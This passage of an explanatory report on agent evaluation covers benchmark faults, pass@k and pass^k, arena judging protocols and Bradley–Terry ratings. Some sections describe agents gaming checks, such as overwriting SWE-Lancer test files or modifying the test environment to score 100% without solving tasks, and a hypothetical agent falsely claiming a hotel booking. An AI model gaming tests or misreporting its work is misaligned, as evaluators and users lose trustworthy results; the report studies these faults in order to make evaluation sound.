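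The simulated customer can also cause a failure. Barres and colleagues measured its error rate at 40% in the retail tasks and 16% in telecom, with critical errors at 12% and 6%. They credit the lower rates in telecom to the customer's tools, which limit what it can do.

### Passing by doing nothing

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of tau-bench's airline tasks. In the tasks it passed, the customer wants something that the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the database should end up unchanged. An agent built on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks.

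A later version had the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues tested the checks for 146 airline and banking tasks in tau2-bench on runs known to be right or wrong. On 23 of the airline tasks, nearly half of that domain, an agent that did nothing received full marks. On 33 other tasks, the check rejected that agent but accepted some near-misses, runs that left out one step or got one value slightly wrong. The checks on these 33 tasks caught only 53% of a task's near-misses on average. The checks on 89 tasks judged every run correctly.

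None of the 146 checks rejected a correct run, but this was an easy test because the correct runs differed from the reference solution only in harmless ways, such as an extra lookup. A check is more likely to reject a run that reaches a different but equally good outcome, as happened when Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy.

Expected outcomes can also be wrong. *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a leaderboard hosted at Princeton, reports known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Some answer keys require the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbids cancelling, and other tasks involve dates that have passed. The highest score listed is 58.8% on all 50 tasks and, according to *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, 83.1% on the 26 without known faults.

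### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues sort these faults into problems of task validity and problems of outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is supposed to measure. Outcome validity means that the check passes if and only if the task is done. Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist turns these conditions into specific items, such as keeping agents away from the answers and confirming that a reference solution passes.

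They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten with the reporting of results. They then used the checklist to repair an eleventh benchmark, CVE-Bench, during its development.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (programming jobs) | Agents could overwrite the test files, even though these were in a password-protected archive | 100% possible without solving a task |
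| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests varied the input values but not their shape or layout in memory | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena (using websites) | Text matching ignored irrelevant additions, and a model judge accepted empty replies | 1.4–5.2% too high |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | Websites changed after release, which broke 13 of 46 browser tasks | 28 points too low for one agent |
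| CVE-Bench (attacking web software) | A database attack counted if a SLEEP command appeared in the log, whether or not it ran | About 33 points too high |

Most of these faults inflate scores, but that may partly reflect how people look for them. It is easy to build an agent that cheats or does nothing and see whether it passes. Finding valid work that a check wrongly rejects takes an expert. When OpenAI hired such experts for SWE-bench Verified, they mainly found overly strict tests.

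The size of an effect can also mislead. The KernelBench figure comes from re-examining code that a real system had produced, whereas the SWE-Lancer figure only shows what an agent could score by exploiting the tests. Zhang and colleagues cite a similar exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks. It worked because the tests ran in an environment that the agent could modify. The exploit wouldn't affect the score of an agent that didn't use it, but a reader can't tell from the score alone which agents did.

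Several benchmarks have since been corrected. In March 2026 the company Sierra released a corrected version of its customer-service tasks. According to Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, the corrections drew on an outside audit by Amazon and fixes from Anthropic. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) counts changes to 29 of the 50 airline tasks and criticises how they were made. Two of the tasks depend on the same ambiguous policy clause, but the corrected version allows a workaround in one and expects a refusal in the other. Sierra settled each case through the customer's instructions and left the clause as it was, so the next task that depends on it will be ambiguous too.

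In May, Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark of command-line work, corrected 28 tasks. One had asked for a query in PostgreSQL, a database language, while its tests expected a different language. Several tasks that no agent had solved proved solvable once fixed. SWE-bench Pro got a second version in September. Scores from before and after such repairs aren't comparable, so reports of a pass rate should include the benchmark's version.

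### One success in k runs, or k successes

An agent may succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. Two measures describe what happens over several runs. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. Pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced, is the chance that all k succeed. If an evaluator runs a task n times and the agent succeeds c times, the estimates are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

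pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The first formula is therefore one minus the share of groups of k runs that contain only failures, and the second is the share that contain only successes. The evaluator computes both for each task and averages each over the tasks.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs, and k is 2. There are 28 possible pairs of runs. Both runs succeeded in 15 of them, so pass^2 is 15/28, or 0.536. Both runs failed in only one pair, so pass@2 is 27/28, or 0.964. The agent can therefore look mediocre or excellent depending on the measure. When k is 1, both formulas reduce to the ordinary pass rate, c/n, which is 0.75 here.

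Squaring the pass rate, which here gives 0.75² = 0.563, overestimates on average the chance that two runs both succeed. If the true chance of success is p, the square of c/n averages p² + p(1−p)/n, while the share of pairs in which both runs succeed averages exactly p². The error shrinks as n grows, but agent runs are expensive, so n is usually small.

Pass@k suits work where someone can try several times and recognise a success, such as code with good unit tests. Pass^k suits work that has to go right every time, such as cancelling flights in customer service, where Yao and colleagues point out that an agent gets only one chance with each customer.

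Pass^k also depends on how an agent's successes are spread over tasks. Suppose two agents each have a pass rate of 50%. One always solves the same half of the tasks, so its pass^4 is also 50%. The other has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt, so its pass^4 is about 6%. A company could give the first agent only the tasks it always solves, but the second agent has no such tasks.

Real agents fall between passing the same tasks on every run and having the same chance of passing every task. In 2024 GPT-4o passed 61.2% of tau-bench's retail tasks on a single run, but its pass^8, the chance of passing a task on all eight runs, was under 25%. If it had had the same chance of passing every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%.

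Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, found a similar pattern on 97 banking tasks, where agents have to search 698 documents for the right policies and tools. The best single-run result was 25.52%, by GPT-5.2, and no agent scored above 13.40% on pass^4. An agent with the same 25.5% chance of success on every task would have scored only 0.4% on pass^4, so the successes must have been concentrated in a group of tasks that the agents could do fairly reliably.

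Scores on these banking tasks roughly doubled during 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, lists Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. If these are average pass rates for single runs, they are weak evidence of reliability, because a model that averages 51.3% could have a pass^4 anywhere from 7% to 51%.

Some evaluators now use repeated success as their main measure. CAR-bench, a 2026 competition for agents, ranks entrants by pass^3 and gives the single-run rate only for comparison. Princeton's leaderboard instead reports how consistent an agent's outcomes are across runs. An agent that always fails scores well on consistency but not on pass^k. On the cleaned airline tasks, an agent with 32.1% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.69, while one with 80.8% accuracy has 0.65.

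### What a budget buys

More attempts raise pass@k, and more steps within an attempt can raise any pass rate. A score therefore means little unless it is reported with the limits on steps, time or money. Qin and colleagues define the pass rate as the share of instructions completed "within limited budgets".

The equal-cost comparison of tree search (63.8%) with repeated single-line runs (44.5%) also included a single attempt, which had a pass rate of 35.3%. Repetition therefore accounts for about 9 points of the 28.5-point gap between one attempt and tree search, and the other 19 seem to come from the search itself. On instructions that needed tools from several categories, repetition helped less, raising the pass rate from 27.6% to 34.6%, while tree search reached 62.8%.

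The repeated method ran until it succeeded or had used the same budget as tree search, so it is a form of pass@k in which the budget sets k. The 19-point difference may overstate tree search's advantage, because the StableToolBench audit found bias in ToolEval's solvability verdicts.

Agents with similar pass rates can also differ in how much text they process and how long they take. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, when it searched the documents through a command line, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5. But it used 1.7 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) and took about nine times as long, which matters to a customer waiting for a reply.

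Other settings vary under the same benchmark name. Yao and colleagues used GPT-4 as the customer and stopped the agent after 30 actions. *MAD-OPD* (2026) reports results on tau2-bench with Claude Opus 4.6 as the customer, a limit of 300 steps, and a version with more than 75 corrected tasks. Readers can't infer much about a score in one set-up from a score in the other.

Even the number of tasks can differ between evaluations. Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that it leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its systems. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An agent that solved 358 tasks would score 75.1% out of 477 but 71.6% out of 500.

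### Differences too small to count

A pass rate is an estimate from a sample of runs, and its standard error measures how much it would typically vary if the evaluator repeated the evaluation. For a pass rate p from n independent runs, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n), so halving it takes four times as many runs. At a pass rate of 80%, the standard error is 4 percentage points for 100 runs and 1.8 for 500.

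Ruby on Rails (2026), a web framework project, tested models on programming tasks and reported that Grok 4.6 completed 52 of 63 runs (82.5%) and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 50 (79.4%). Each pass rate has a standard error of about 5 points. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, or about 7 points. The difference is 3.2 points, less than half its standard error, so it is no reason to prefer Grok 4.6. Claude Opus 5 completed 58 runs (92.1%), which is 12.7 points higher than Opus 4.8. That gap is about twice its standard error, the usual minimum for taking a difference seriously.

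The top scores on a leaderboard are often very close. In mid-2026 Terminal-Bench listed GPT-5.5 at 83.4% and Claude Fable 5 at 83.1%, each with a margin of error of about 2 points, so their order could easily have been reversed. Each model was running in its own company's harness. In Terminal-Bench's harness the order was reversed, with GPT-5.5 at 78.2% and Claude Fable 5 at 80.4%. On the 97 banking tasks, the top three models are within 0.8 points of each other, which is less than the roughly 1 point that a single task is worth.

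Running each task several times reduces the error due to chance variation between runs, but not the error due to which tasks are in the benchmark. If an agent always solves half of the 97 banking tasks and never solves the rest, a thousand runs of each would measure its pass rate on those 97 precisely. As an estimate for banking work in general, that pass rate would still have a standard error of 5 points, which only more tasks would reduce.

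Comparing two agents task by task can be more precise, because tasks on which both get the same result cancel out. In one of Jimenez and colleagues' early experiments, Claude 2 solved 110 of SWE-bench's tasks and SWE-Llama 13b solved 91. Claude 2 solved 42% of the tasks that SWE-Llama did, or about 38, so Claude 2 alone solved about 72 tasks and SWE-Llama alone solved about 53. The standard error of the 19-task difference is roughly the square root of 72 + 53, or 11 tasks, compared with 14 if the two scores are treated as independent. Even with the smaller error, Claude 2's lead is less than two standard errors.

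## How two agent runs are compared

When two agents both pass or both fail a task, their pass rates give no reason to prefer either, but a judge who looks at both runs can still pick one. The result depends on choices the evaluator makes: who writes the task, which agents attempt it and under what conditions, what the judge sees, which verdicts the judge can give, and when the judge learns the agents' names.

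### ToolEval's win rate

For ToolEval, Qin and colleagues had ChatGPT write the tasks. They gave it the documentation of a few APIs and asked for requests that would use several of them, with made-up details such as addresses and product names. In one sample request, a fictional user wants to name a newborn cat after Kobe and needs cat facts, basketball news and a hotel for the party. Since the requests didn't come from real users, there is no user to ask which answer was more helpful.

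ToolEval compares each agent's run with a run by a fixed reference agent, which is ChatGPT following a single line of action. If only one run passed, that run wins automatically. If both passed or both failed, a ChatGPT judge reads the request and the two trajectories and applies six criteria.

| Criterion | Which run is better |
|---|---|
| Information richness | The one with the significantly fuller answer; similar answers that are both sufficient tie |
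| Factuality | The one that describes more accurately what it did and what failed |
| Reasoning | The one that explains the failure in more detail, if the request is unresolved |
| Milestones | The one that reached more milestones along the way |
| Exploration | The one that tried more potentially useful APIs |
| Cost | The one with fewer repeated calls, if both used the same number of APIs |

The judge answers win, lose or tie, and a majority vote decides the result, as it does for the pass rate. The published list doesn't include weights for the criteria or define "milestone".

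Exploring more APIs conflicts with keeping costs low. Suppose one agent finds the answer with its first call, and another makes the same call and then tries four more APIs. The second agent wins on exploration, and the cost criterion doesn't apply because the two used different numbers of APIs. This makes sense if both runs failed, because the second agent did more before giving up. If both succeeded, the extra calls could be a useful cross-check or a waste of money. The written criteria favor the longer search, but Qin and colleagues found that human experts often disagreed with each other, some preferring a quick answer from a few APIs and others an extensive search.

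Because of the automatic rule, the win rate partly reflects the pass rate, but the two can rank agents differently, as they did on StableToolBench. In *Small LLMs Are Weak Tool Learners*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2024) used ToolEval to test an agent made of three small models. Its larger version passed 72.2% of tasks and GPT-4 with tree search passed 71.1%, but GPT-4 had the higher win rate, 70.4% against 67.7%.

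These figures can be used to calculate how much the judge contributed to an agent's margin, which is its wins minus its losses. The automatic rule contributes exactly the difference between the agent's pass rate and the reference agent's pass rate of 40.2%, and the judge's comparisons account for the rest. GPT-4's margin was 40.8 points, of which the automatic rule contributed 30.9 and the judge about 10. For the three-model agent, the judge contributed only about 3 points.

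### The hotel example under the six criteria

In the invented hotel example, Agent A booked a room and described it clumsily, while Agent B only claimed to have booked one. Under ToolEval's rules, A passes and B fails, so A should win automatically, without a comparison on the six criteria.

The criteria matter if the judge accepts B's message as true and passes both runs. A should then win on factuality, because B's account is false, and on milestones, because only A made a booking. Richness is about even, and A's clumsy prose doesn't count against it under any of the six criteria. But a judge that has accepted B's account once may well do so again on factuality. The result could then depend on exploration, which B would win if the error had led it to try a second hotel API.

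If the hotel tool is down for both agents, and one admits it while the other claims success, both runs fail because the news tools worked and the answers are incomplete. The honest agent does better on factuality and reasoning, so the win rate can reflect the difference between a truthful report of failure and an invented success. An honest failure still loses to any run that passes.

### CoArena's blind protocol

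People can compare the runs instead of a model. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) described a public website that ranks chat models by visitors' votes. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the site picks two models to answer a visitor's prompt and offers four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

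Agents are harder to compare this way because a run takes minutes and can change things outside the conversation. Kovuru and Jannu (2026), in *CoArena*, set out a detailed design for agents that operate a computer desktop. They work for the arena's maker, and they state that none of their figures measures a deployed system. The paper is therefore useful as a description of a protocol, but it isn't evidence that the protocol works well. A comparison goes as follows:

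1. A user submits an instruction, with attachments or a starting web address if needed. The system checks that the user has agreed to publication and hasn't recently submitted nearly the same task.
2. The system draws two agents, favouring those with few past comparisons and pairs that look evenly matched.
3. Two new, isolated virtual desktops start together. Both agents get identical instructions, attachments and tool descriptions, and the same limits on steps and time. The system records every action and a screenshot of every step.
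4. Once both runs have ended, a judge can replay them, read the final messages and open any files the agents delivered. Labels show only which side each run is on.
5. The judge chooses a side, declares a tie, declares both unacceptable, or abstains. The server withholds the agents' names until the judge has voted.

In the paper's sample task, a user wants a nonstop economy fare from San Francisco to New York and tells the agent to stop before payment. One agent finds a fare and stops. The other picks a flight that isn't nonstop and continues to the payment page. Both runs end within seven minutes of the request, and the first judge arrives about three hours later.

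Several rules protect the blinding and the quality of the votes. The system excludes a comparison if the judge could see a model's name. It also shuffles which side each agent appears on, gives less weight to judges who tend to favour one side, and removes votes cast faster than anyone could have read the results. These rules can't stop a judge from recognising an agent by its style.

### How the pair is drawn and kept on equal terms

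*BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) compares web-browsing agents that the platform draws at random. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an arena for data analysis, lets the user choose one of the two models. Copilot Arena, described in the next part, compares suggestions inside a code editor.

| System | Who picks the pair | What the judge sees | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
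| ToolEval | Evaluator, always with the same reference agent | Request and both trajectories | Win, lose, tie |
| Chatbot Arena | Platform | Two answers | A, B, tie, both bad |
| Copilot Arena | Platform, favouring fast pairs | Two code completions | Top or bottom; the user can ignore both |
| BrowserArena | Platform, at random | Outputs and an animation of the steps | A, B, tie; "both bad" votes don't count |
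| DSArena | User picks one model, platform the other | Two complete analyses | A or B |
| CoArena | Platform, favouring new agents and close matches | Replays, final messages and files | A, B, tie, both unacceptable, abstain |

A fixed reference agent makes scores easy to calculate, but it becomes less useful as agents improve. If two new agents both beat the reference almost every time, their win rates will hardly differ, even if one would usually beat the other. CoArena avoids this by favoring close matches. Kovuru and Jannu calculate that a vote on a pair where one side wins 90% of the time carries about a third as much information as a vote on an even pair.

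Letting users pick a model creates a different problem, because they may save a model with a strong reputation for their hardest tasks and so give it a different mix of work from the others. Each comparison is still fair, since both models get the same task, but the overall results may depend on which models users chose for which tasks. For this sort of reason, CoArena draws models regardless of the user's input.

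Starting both runs at the same time matters because the web changes, and a fare that one agent finds at noon may be gone an hour later. Because ToolBench's live APIs kept failing, Shen and colleagues added a test that compares each step with a stored reference and makes no live calls. This gives every agent the same conditions, but it again requires a single correct path, which Qin and colleagues had judged infeasible to write down.

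CoArena isolates the agents' desktops, but both agents use the same live websites. If both try to book the last room in a hotel, the faster one gets it and the other fails without having made a mistake. If there are plenty of rooms, the user may end up with two bookings. The sample flight task avoids both problems by stopping before payment, so it doesn't test whether either agent could complete the purchase.

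### Voting inside a code editor

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen et al., 2025) collected votes from programmers while they worked. Its editor extension shows two completions of the user's code, one above the other. The user presses Tab to accept the top one or Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one, and accepting a completion counts as a vote for the model that wrote it. The user can also ignore both and keep typing. After a vote, the extension reveals the two models.

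The tasks are real, and the person voting has to use the result. This advantage would carry over to agents, though their runs are much longer than these completions. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.62 (1 would mean the same order) with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking, and of 0.10 or less with three fixed coding benchmarks. Chi, Chen and colleagues attribute the differences to the tasks. The correlations are rough because they are based on only ten models.

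The method yields few votes for the number of suggestions. In three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes from more than 4.5 million suggestions. That is about one vote for every 200 to 400 pairs, depending on whether the 4.5 million counts single completions or pairs. The median vote took seven seconds, enough time to read a short completion but not to test it.

Users also chose the top completion 86% of the time. Random ordering stops this bias from favouring any particular model, but the bias still hides differences in quality. If users always chose the better completion when it was on top, the 86% figure implies that they chose it only 28% of the time when it was underneath. Even in this best case, the better completion would win only 64% of votes on average, however much better it was.

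The extension waits until both completions are ready, so that a fast model doesn't win by appearing first. This leaves speed out of the comparison, although a programmer choosing a tool would care about it. Speed still affects whether users vote, because they were less likely to accept either completion after a long wait. Chi, Chen and colleagues therefore showed fast pairs more often, which cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds. Slower pairs got fewer votes as a result, though every model received at least 2,000.

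### Who should judge

The person who submitted a task knows what they wanted, including anything they left out of the request. But they may have used an agent because they couldn't do the work themselves, and if so they may not notice mistakes. On DSArena, users chose the more correct report in only 40.5% of 37 cases where the other report had better figures, though model judges decided which report was more correct.

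Outsiders know what the user wants only from the written request, and they have less reason to be careful. In BrowserArena, paid outsiders took 57 seconds on average to judge a pair. Experts are better able to find errors, and OpenAI uses them as graders in GDPval, its benchmark of professional work. However, they cost more and may not share the user's priorities. Chiang and colleagues found good agreement between ordinary voters and experts on chat answers. That is encouraging, but a chat answer is fully visible on the screen, while an agent's mistake may be hidden in one of thirty steps.

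CoArena lets submitters judge their own tasks blind, then drops their vote if anyone else has voted. This works for the flight task, since any careful person can check whether a flight is nonstop. It seems wrong for another of the paper's sample tasks, summarizing the differences between two shops' return policies "that matter to a buyer", because the buyer is probably the best judge of what matters. The rule may have little effect at first. Kovuru and Jannu expect the submitter to be the only judge of many comparisons in a young arena, and they propose publishing the share of such comparisons beside the ratings.

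To measure how often judges agree, CoArena assigns three judges instead of one to a random share of its comparisons. It selects these comparisons before the runs begin, because using whichever ones attracted three votes would overrepresent short and popular tasks. A side needs at least two of the three votes to win, and the result counts as one comparison in the rankings.

### What the judge should see

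For some work, two agent runs can be compared by their final outputs alone. In *LH-Bench* (2026), annotators compare two interfaces that agents built from the same design, with that design available for reference. They don't see the agents' names or any scores from model judges. Judging only the interface makes sense because it is what the client would receive.

An agent can also cause damage that doesn't show in its final output. One of CoArena's sample tasks is to add a column to a spreadsheet and save the result under a new name. An agent could deliver a perfect new file and also overwrite the original. A judge would miss this by opening only the new file, but might notice it by watching the replay. Replays take time, though, and a tired judge may skip to the end even when the full trajectory is available.

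In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) measured how much more often a model judge agrees with users when it sees more than the code. They used 6,858 pairs of websites that coding agents had built for real users, who had tried the sites for at least a minute before voting. Gemini 3 Flash matched the users' choices 65.6% of the time from the code alone, 67.6% with a screenshot added, and 69.1% with both the screenshot and a record of another model using the sites. GPT-5.6 Luna showed no clear improvement from either addition.

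The same work found a larger gain when the judge had to decide whether particular features of a game worked. A record of someone playing the game raised the judge's accuracy from 77.0% to 81.6%. The gain was probably larger because a broken feature is easier to spot in use than in code, whereas a preference between two websites also depends on the user's taste.

### Ties, stopped runs and missing votes

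DSArena has no tie button, so every vote produces a winner. A user who sees no real difference still has to choose, and may do so for a trivial reason. A tie button avoids this, but a tie vote doesn't show whether both runs were good or both were bad. CoArena therefore records "both unacceptable" separately, but counts it as a tie in the ratings. If two agents both ruin a spreadsheet, the effect on the ratings is the same as if both had done the job perfectly. To see the difference, a reader would need the number of "both unacceptable" votes.

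An abstention doesn't affect the ratings. CoArena returns the comparison to the queue and records the judge's reason. If many judges abstain on one type of task, the task probably needs an expert.

Stopped runs are a more serious problem. CoArena excludes a comparison if the submitter ended one side early, because there is no way to know what the agent would have delivered. But a user who gives up on a slow agent is also expressing a preference. Sun and colleagues report that when DSArena users stopped one run after the other had finished, 80.6% of the stops came within ten minutes. Suppose a slow agent takes part in 100 comparisons, users stop it in 30, and it wins 42 of the other 70. Its win rate is 60% if the stopped runs are left out and 42% if they count as losses.

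CoArena leaves out a comparison if an outage kept one agent from producing a trajectory. This is fair if outages are rare, but an agent that is often unavailable would keep avoiding losses even though its users would experience the outages. Copilot Arena shows only one completion if the other model returns nothing, so that other model presumably avoids a loss too.

Most people who could vote never do, and those who vote may be more patient or have more free time than the rest. Collecting more votes in the same way won't correct for that. Excluded comparisons are easier to deal with, because the arena has a record of them. CoArena's design includes publishing a count of every exclusion beside the ratings. If an arena broke those counts down by agent, readers could work out how a slow agent would rank if every stopped run were a loss.

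## From verdicts to win rates and rankings

A verdict records which of two runs a judge preferred on one task. To compare agents overall, an evaluator has to combine many verdicts, either into a win rate against one fixed opponent or into a rating for each agent being compared.

### Ties and the choice of opponent

A win rate against a fixed reference agent is the simplest summary, but it needs a rule for ties. In Qin and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT with tree search won 56.9% of its comparisons with the reference agent, tied 14.7% and lost 28.4%. They report a win rate of 64.3% in their main results because they counted each tie as half a win for each side. This rule narrows the gap between ChatGPT with tree search and GPT-4 following a single line of action, which won 58.3% and tied 12.1%.

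| Treatment of ties | ChatGPT, tree search | GPT-4, single line |
|---|---|---|
| Count as losses | 56.9% | 58.3% |
| Count as half a win | 64.3% | 64.4% |
| Dropped | 66.7% | 66.3% |

GPT-4 leads by 1.4 points under the first rule and trails by 0.4 under the last, on the same verdicts.

The win rate also depends on the opponent. An agent that wins 64% of the time against ChatGPT might win 95% against a weaker opponent and 10% against a stronger one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends a fixed baseline for comparing several models by win rate.

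An arena usually has no fixed baseline, so an agent's raw win rate depends partly on which opponents it faced. In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), people played pairs of browser games that coding agents had built from the same specification, then voted without knowing which agent built which. GPT-6 Astra won 66.2% of its comparisons and GPT-6.1 Sol won 62.8%. After an adjustment for opponents and for how often each pairing came up, their expected win rates against an average opponent were 69.2% and 69.1%. The same adjustment widened GLM-5.3's lead over Kimi K3 from 3 points to 10.

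### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual way to adjust for opponents is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each agent a positive number and assumes that A's chance of beating B is A's share of their two numbers added together. If the numbers are written as e^a and e^b, then dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^a gives:

P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a−b))

Here a and b are the strengths of agents A and B. The odds of A winning are e^(a−b), so if the strengths are equal, A has a 50% chance of winning. The odds depend only on the difference in strength, so adding the same amount to every agent's strength changes no prediction.

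To estimate the strengths, the evaluator looks for the values that make the observed verdicts most probable. For each comparison, let y be 1 if the first agent won and 0 if it lost, and let p be the model's probability of a win. The quantity to maximise is the log-likelihood, summed over all comparisons:

L = Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

At the maximum of the likelihood, each agent's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If two agents have equal records, the one that faced stronger opponents must have a higher strength to account for its wins.

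An agent that has never lost has no finite strength estimate, because a higher strength always fits its record better. Kovuru and Jannu therefore subtract a penalty, (r/2) Σ θ², where θ is each agent's strength and r is 0.001. Bai and colleagues use the same penalty. It hardly affects the rating of an agent with a mixed record but largely determines the rating of an undefeated one. CoArena is therefore designed to withhold an agent's fitted rating until the agent has 30 comparisons.

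Arenas usually convert strengths to the scale of Elo, the chess rating system:

R = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) θ ≈ 1000 + 173.7 θ

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning. The starting value of 1000 is arbitrary.

Chatbot Arena first used Elo's original method, which adjusts both models' ratings after each vote, with larger changes when the result is unexpected. The final ratings therefore depend on the order of the votes. A Bradley–Terry fit uses all the votes at once, so their order doesn't matter.

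### A worked example with three agents

Suppose A beats B in 30 of 40 comparisons, B beats C in 30 of 40, and A and C are never compared. A's odds against B are 3 to 1, so their strengths differ by ln 3, or 1.10, which is 191 points. B leads C by the same amount, so A leads C by 382 points. Multiplying the two odds gives A odds of 9 to 1 against C, so the model predicts that A would beat C nine times in ten.

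That prediction is rough because there are so few votes. The standard error of a difference in strength is 1/√(np(1−p)), or 0.37 for each of the two pairs. These combine to a standard error of 0.52 for A against C, so a 95% interval for A's chance of beating C runs from about 77% to 96%.

The interval also assumes that the model is right. For that, one strength per agent has to predict the win rate in every pairing, not just which agent is better, and the judges and tasks have to be comparable across pairs. If programmers compared A with B on code while travellers compared B with C on hotel bookings, we could infer little from the two results about how A compares with C.

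Suppose A and C do meet 40 times, and A wins only 24. No set of strengths fits all three results, so the model can only approximate them. It now puts A 86 points ahead of B and predicts that A beats B 62% of the time and C 73% of the time. A actually beat B 75% of the time and C 60% of the time.

If C had instead won 30 of the 40 against A, the preferences would form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Each agent would have 40 wins and 40 losses, so the model would rate all three equally and predict even odds for every pair. The result for a given pair would be a better guide to choosing between those two agents.

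A single rating can also hide large differences between types of task. Li, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale*, compared ways of giving Claude Code "skills", which are folders of instructions and scripts. Claude Opus 4.5 judged each pair of outputs in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie. One version planned how to combine the skills, and another simply had access to all 200. With ties counted as half-wins, both scored 14.5 out of 24 on video tasks, but on web tasks the planning version scored 21.5 and the other scored 4. The overall ratings, 100 for the planning version and 24.3 for the other, don't show that the two did equally well on video.

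### Half-wins and unequal sampling

The standard way to include ties is to set y to one half, so that ten ties count the same as five wins and five losses. Kovuru and Jannu point to two older alternatives that predict ties directly. Rao and Kupper's model adds a threshold that an agent's advantage must exceed to produce a win, and Davidson's adds a separate tendency to tie. Both need enough ties to estimate the extra parameter. Kovuru and Jannu think one tie in seven votes would be enough, but they haven't measured how much the intervals would change.

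3D GameDev Arena, like CoArena, counts a "both bad" vote as a tie, which can shrink a large difference between agents' scores. Suppose that of 100 people comparing agents A and B, 30 prefer A, 10 prefer B and 60 reject both. If each tie counts as half a win for both agents, A scores 60% and leads by 70 rating points. If the arena drops the "both bad" votes, as BrowserArena does, A scores 75% and leads by 191 rating points. The second calculation better describes the people who had a preference, but it leaves out the 60 who rejected both.

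Arenas also draw some pairings more often than others. Bai and colleagues correct for this by weighting each vote by one divided by the probability of drawing that type of pairing, so a vote on a pairing with probability 0.1 counts four times as much as one on a pairing with probability 0.4. If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, enough votes would give the same strengths with or without weights. When it is only roughly right, an unweighted fit mostly matches the frequent pairings, so the ranking partly depends on how often the arena draws each pairing. The weights reduce this problem but make the ratings noisier, since a few votes on rare pairings can have a large effect.

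Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a study in which Bradley–Terry rankings were accurate only when the models had equal numbers of comparisons. Otherwise, a new model could appear stronger than it was. Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports that also tracks each rating's uncertainty, gave more consistent results. Elo rankings depended heavily on how users set them up.

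### How many votes are enough

If an agent wins 55% of 200 votes, it may not be better at all. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends the Wilson interval, which is more reliable than the simplest formula when a win rate is close to 0% or 100%. For a win rate p from n votes, its ends are:

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The 95% interval for the agent's win rate (z = 1.96) is 48% to 62%. On the Elo scale, the agent could be between 13 points behind its opponent and 83 points ahead. Excluding 50% from the interval would take about 385 votes at the same win rate.

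Many arenas use the bootstrap to calculate intervals for the ratings in a full ranking. The evaluator draws a new set of votes at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and fits the ratings again. After many rounds, the middle 95% of an agent's ratings gives its interval. *VisionArena* (2024), an arena for models that can interpret images, used 100 rounds.

Both methods treat votes as independent, but one person's votes tend to reflect the same tastes. Suppose the 200 votes came from 10 people who cast 20 each, and the correlation between votes by the same person was 0.1. The votes would carry about as much information as 69 independent votes, and the interval would widen to 43% to 66%. A bootstrap can account for this by resampling people instead of votes.

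Kovuru and Jannu use a formula that groups votes by judge, and publish no interval unless there are more judges than agents. Bai and colleagues say a completed study must disclose how it handled repeat votes, how many votes it collected and how uncertain the results are when votes are grouped by participant. They report their own preference scores, which they call preliminary, without intervals, so the 0.1-point gap between the top two shouldn't be used to rank one above the other.

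Rankings are easy to misread even with proper intervals, because two agents' intervals can overlap when one agent is probably better. In Kovuru and Jannu's invented example of five agents and 211 votes, the top agent has a rating of 1140, with an interval from 1073 to 1206, and the second has 1050, with an interval from 988 to 1111. When Kovuru and Jannu repeatedly redrew the ratings to reflect their uncertainty, the first agent came top 97.3% of the time. Chatbot Arena's method, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes it, is more cautious and would treat the two as indistinguishable because their intervals overlap.

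Arena, which runs Chatbot Arena, now publishes a "rank spread" beside each model's rank, which is the range from the best to the worst position that the intervals allow.

### What first place leaves open

An agent can rank first even if every agent fails. The rating model uses only differences in strength, so a field of excellent agents and a field of useless ones can produce identical ratings. In 3D GameDev Arena, GPT-6 Astra had the highest preference score, but its games scored only 59.4 out of 100 on tests of whether they worked as specified. The best score on those tests was 64.7.

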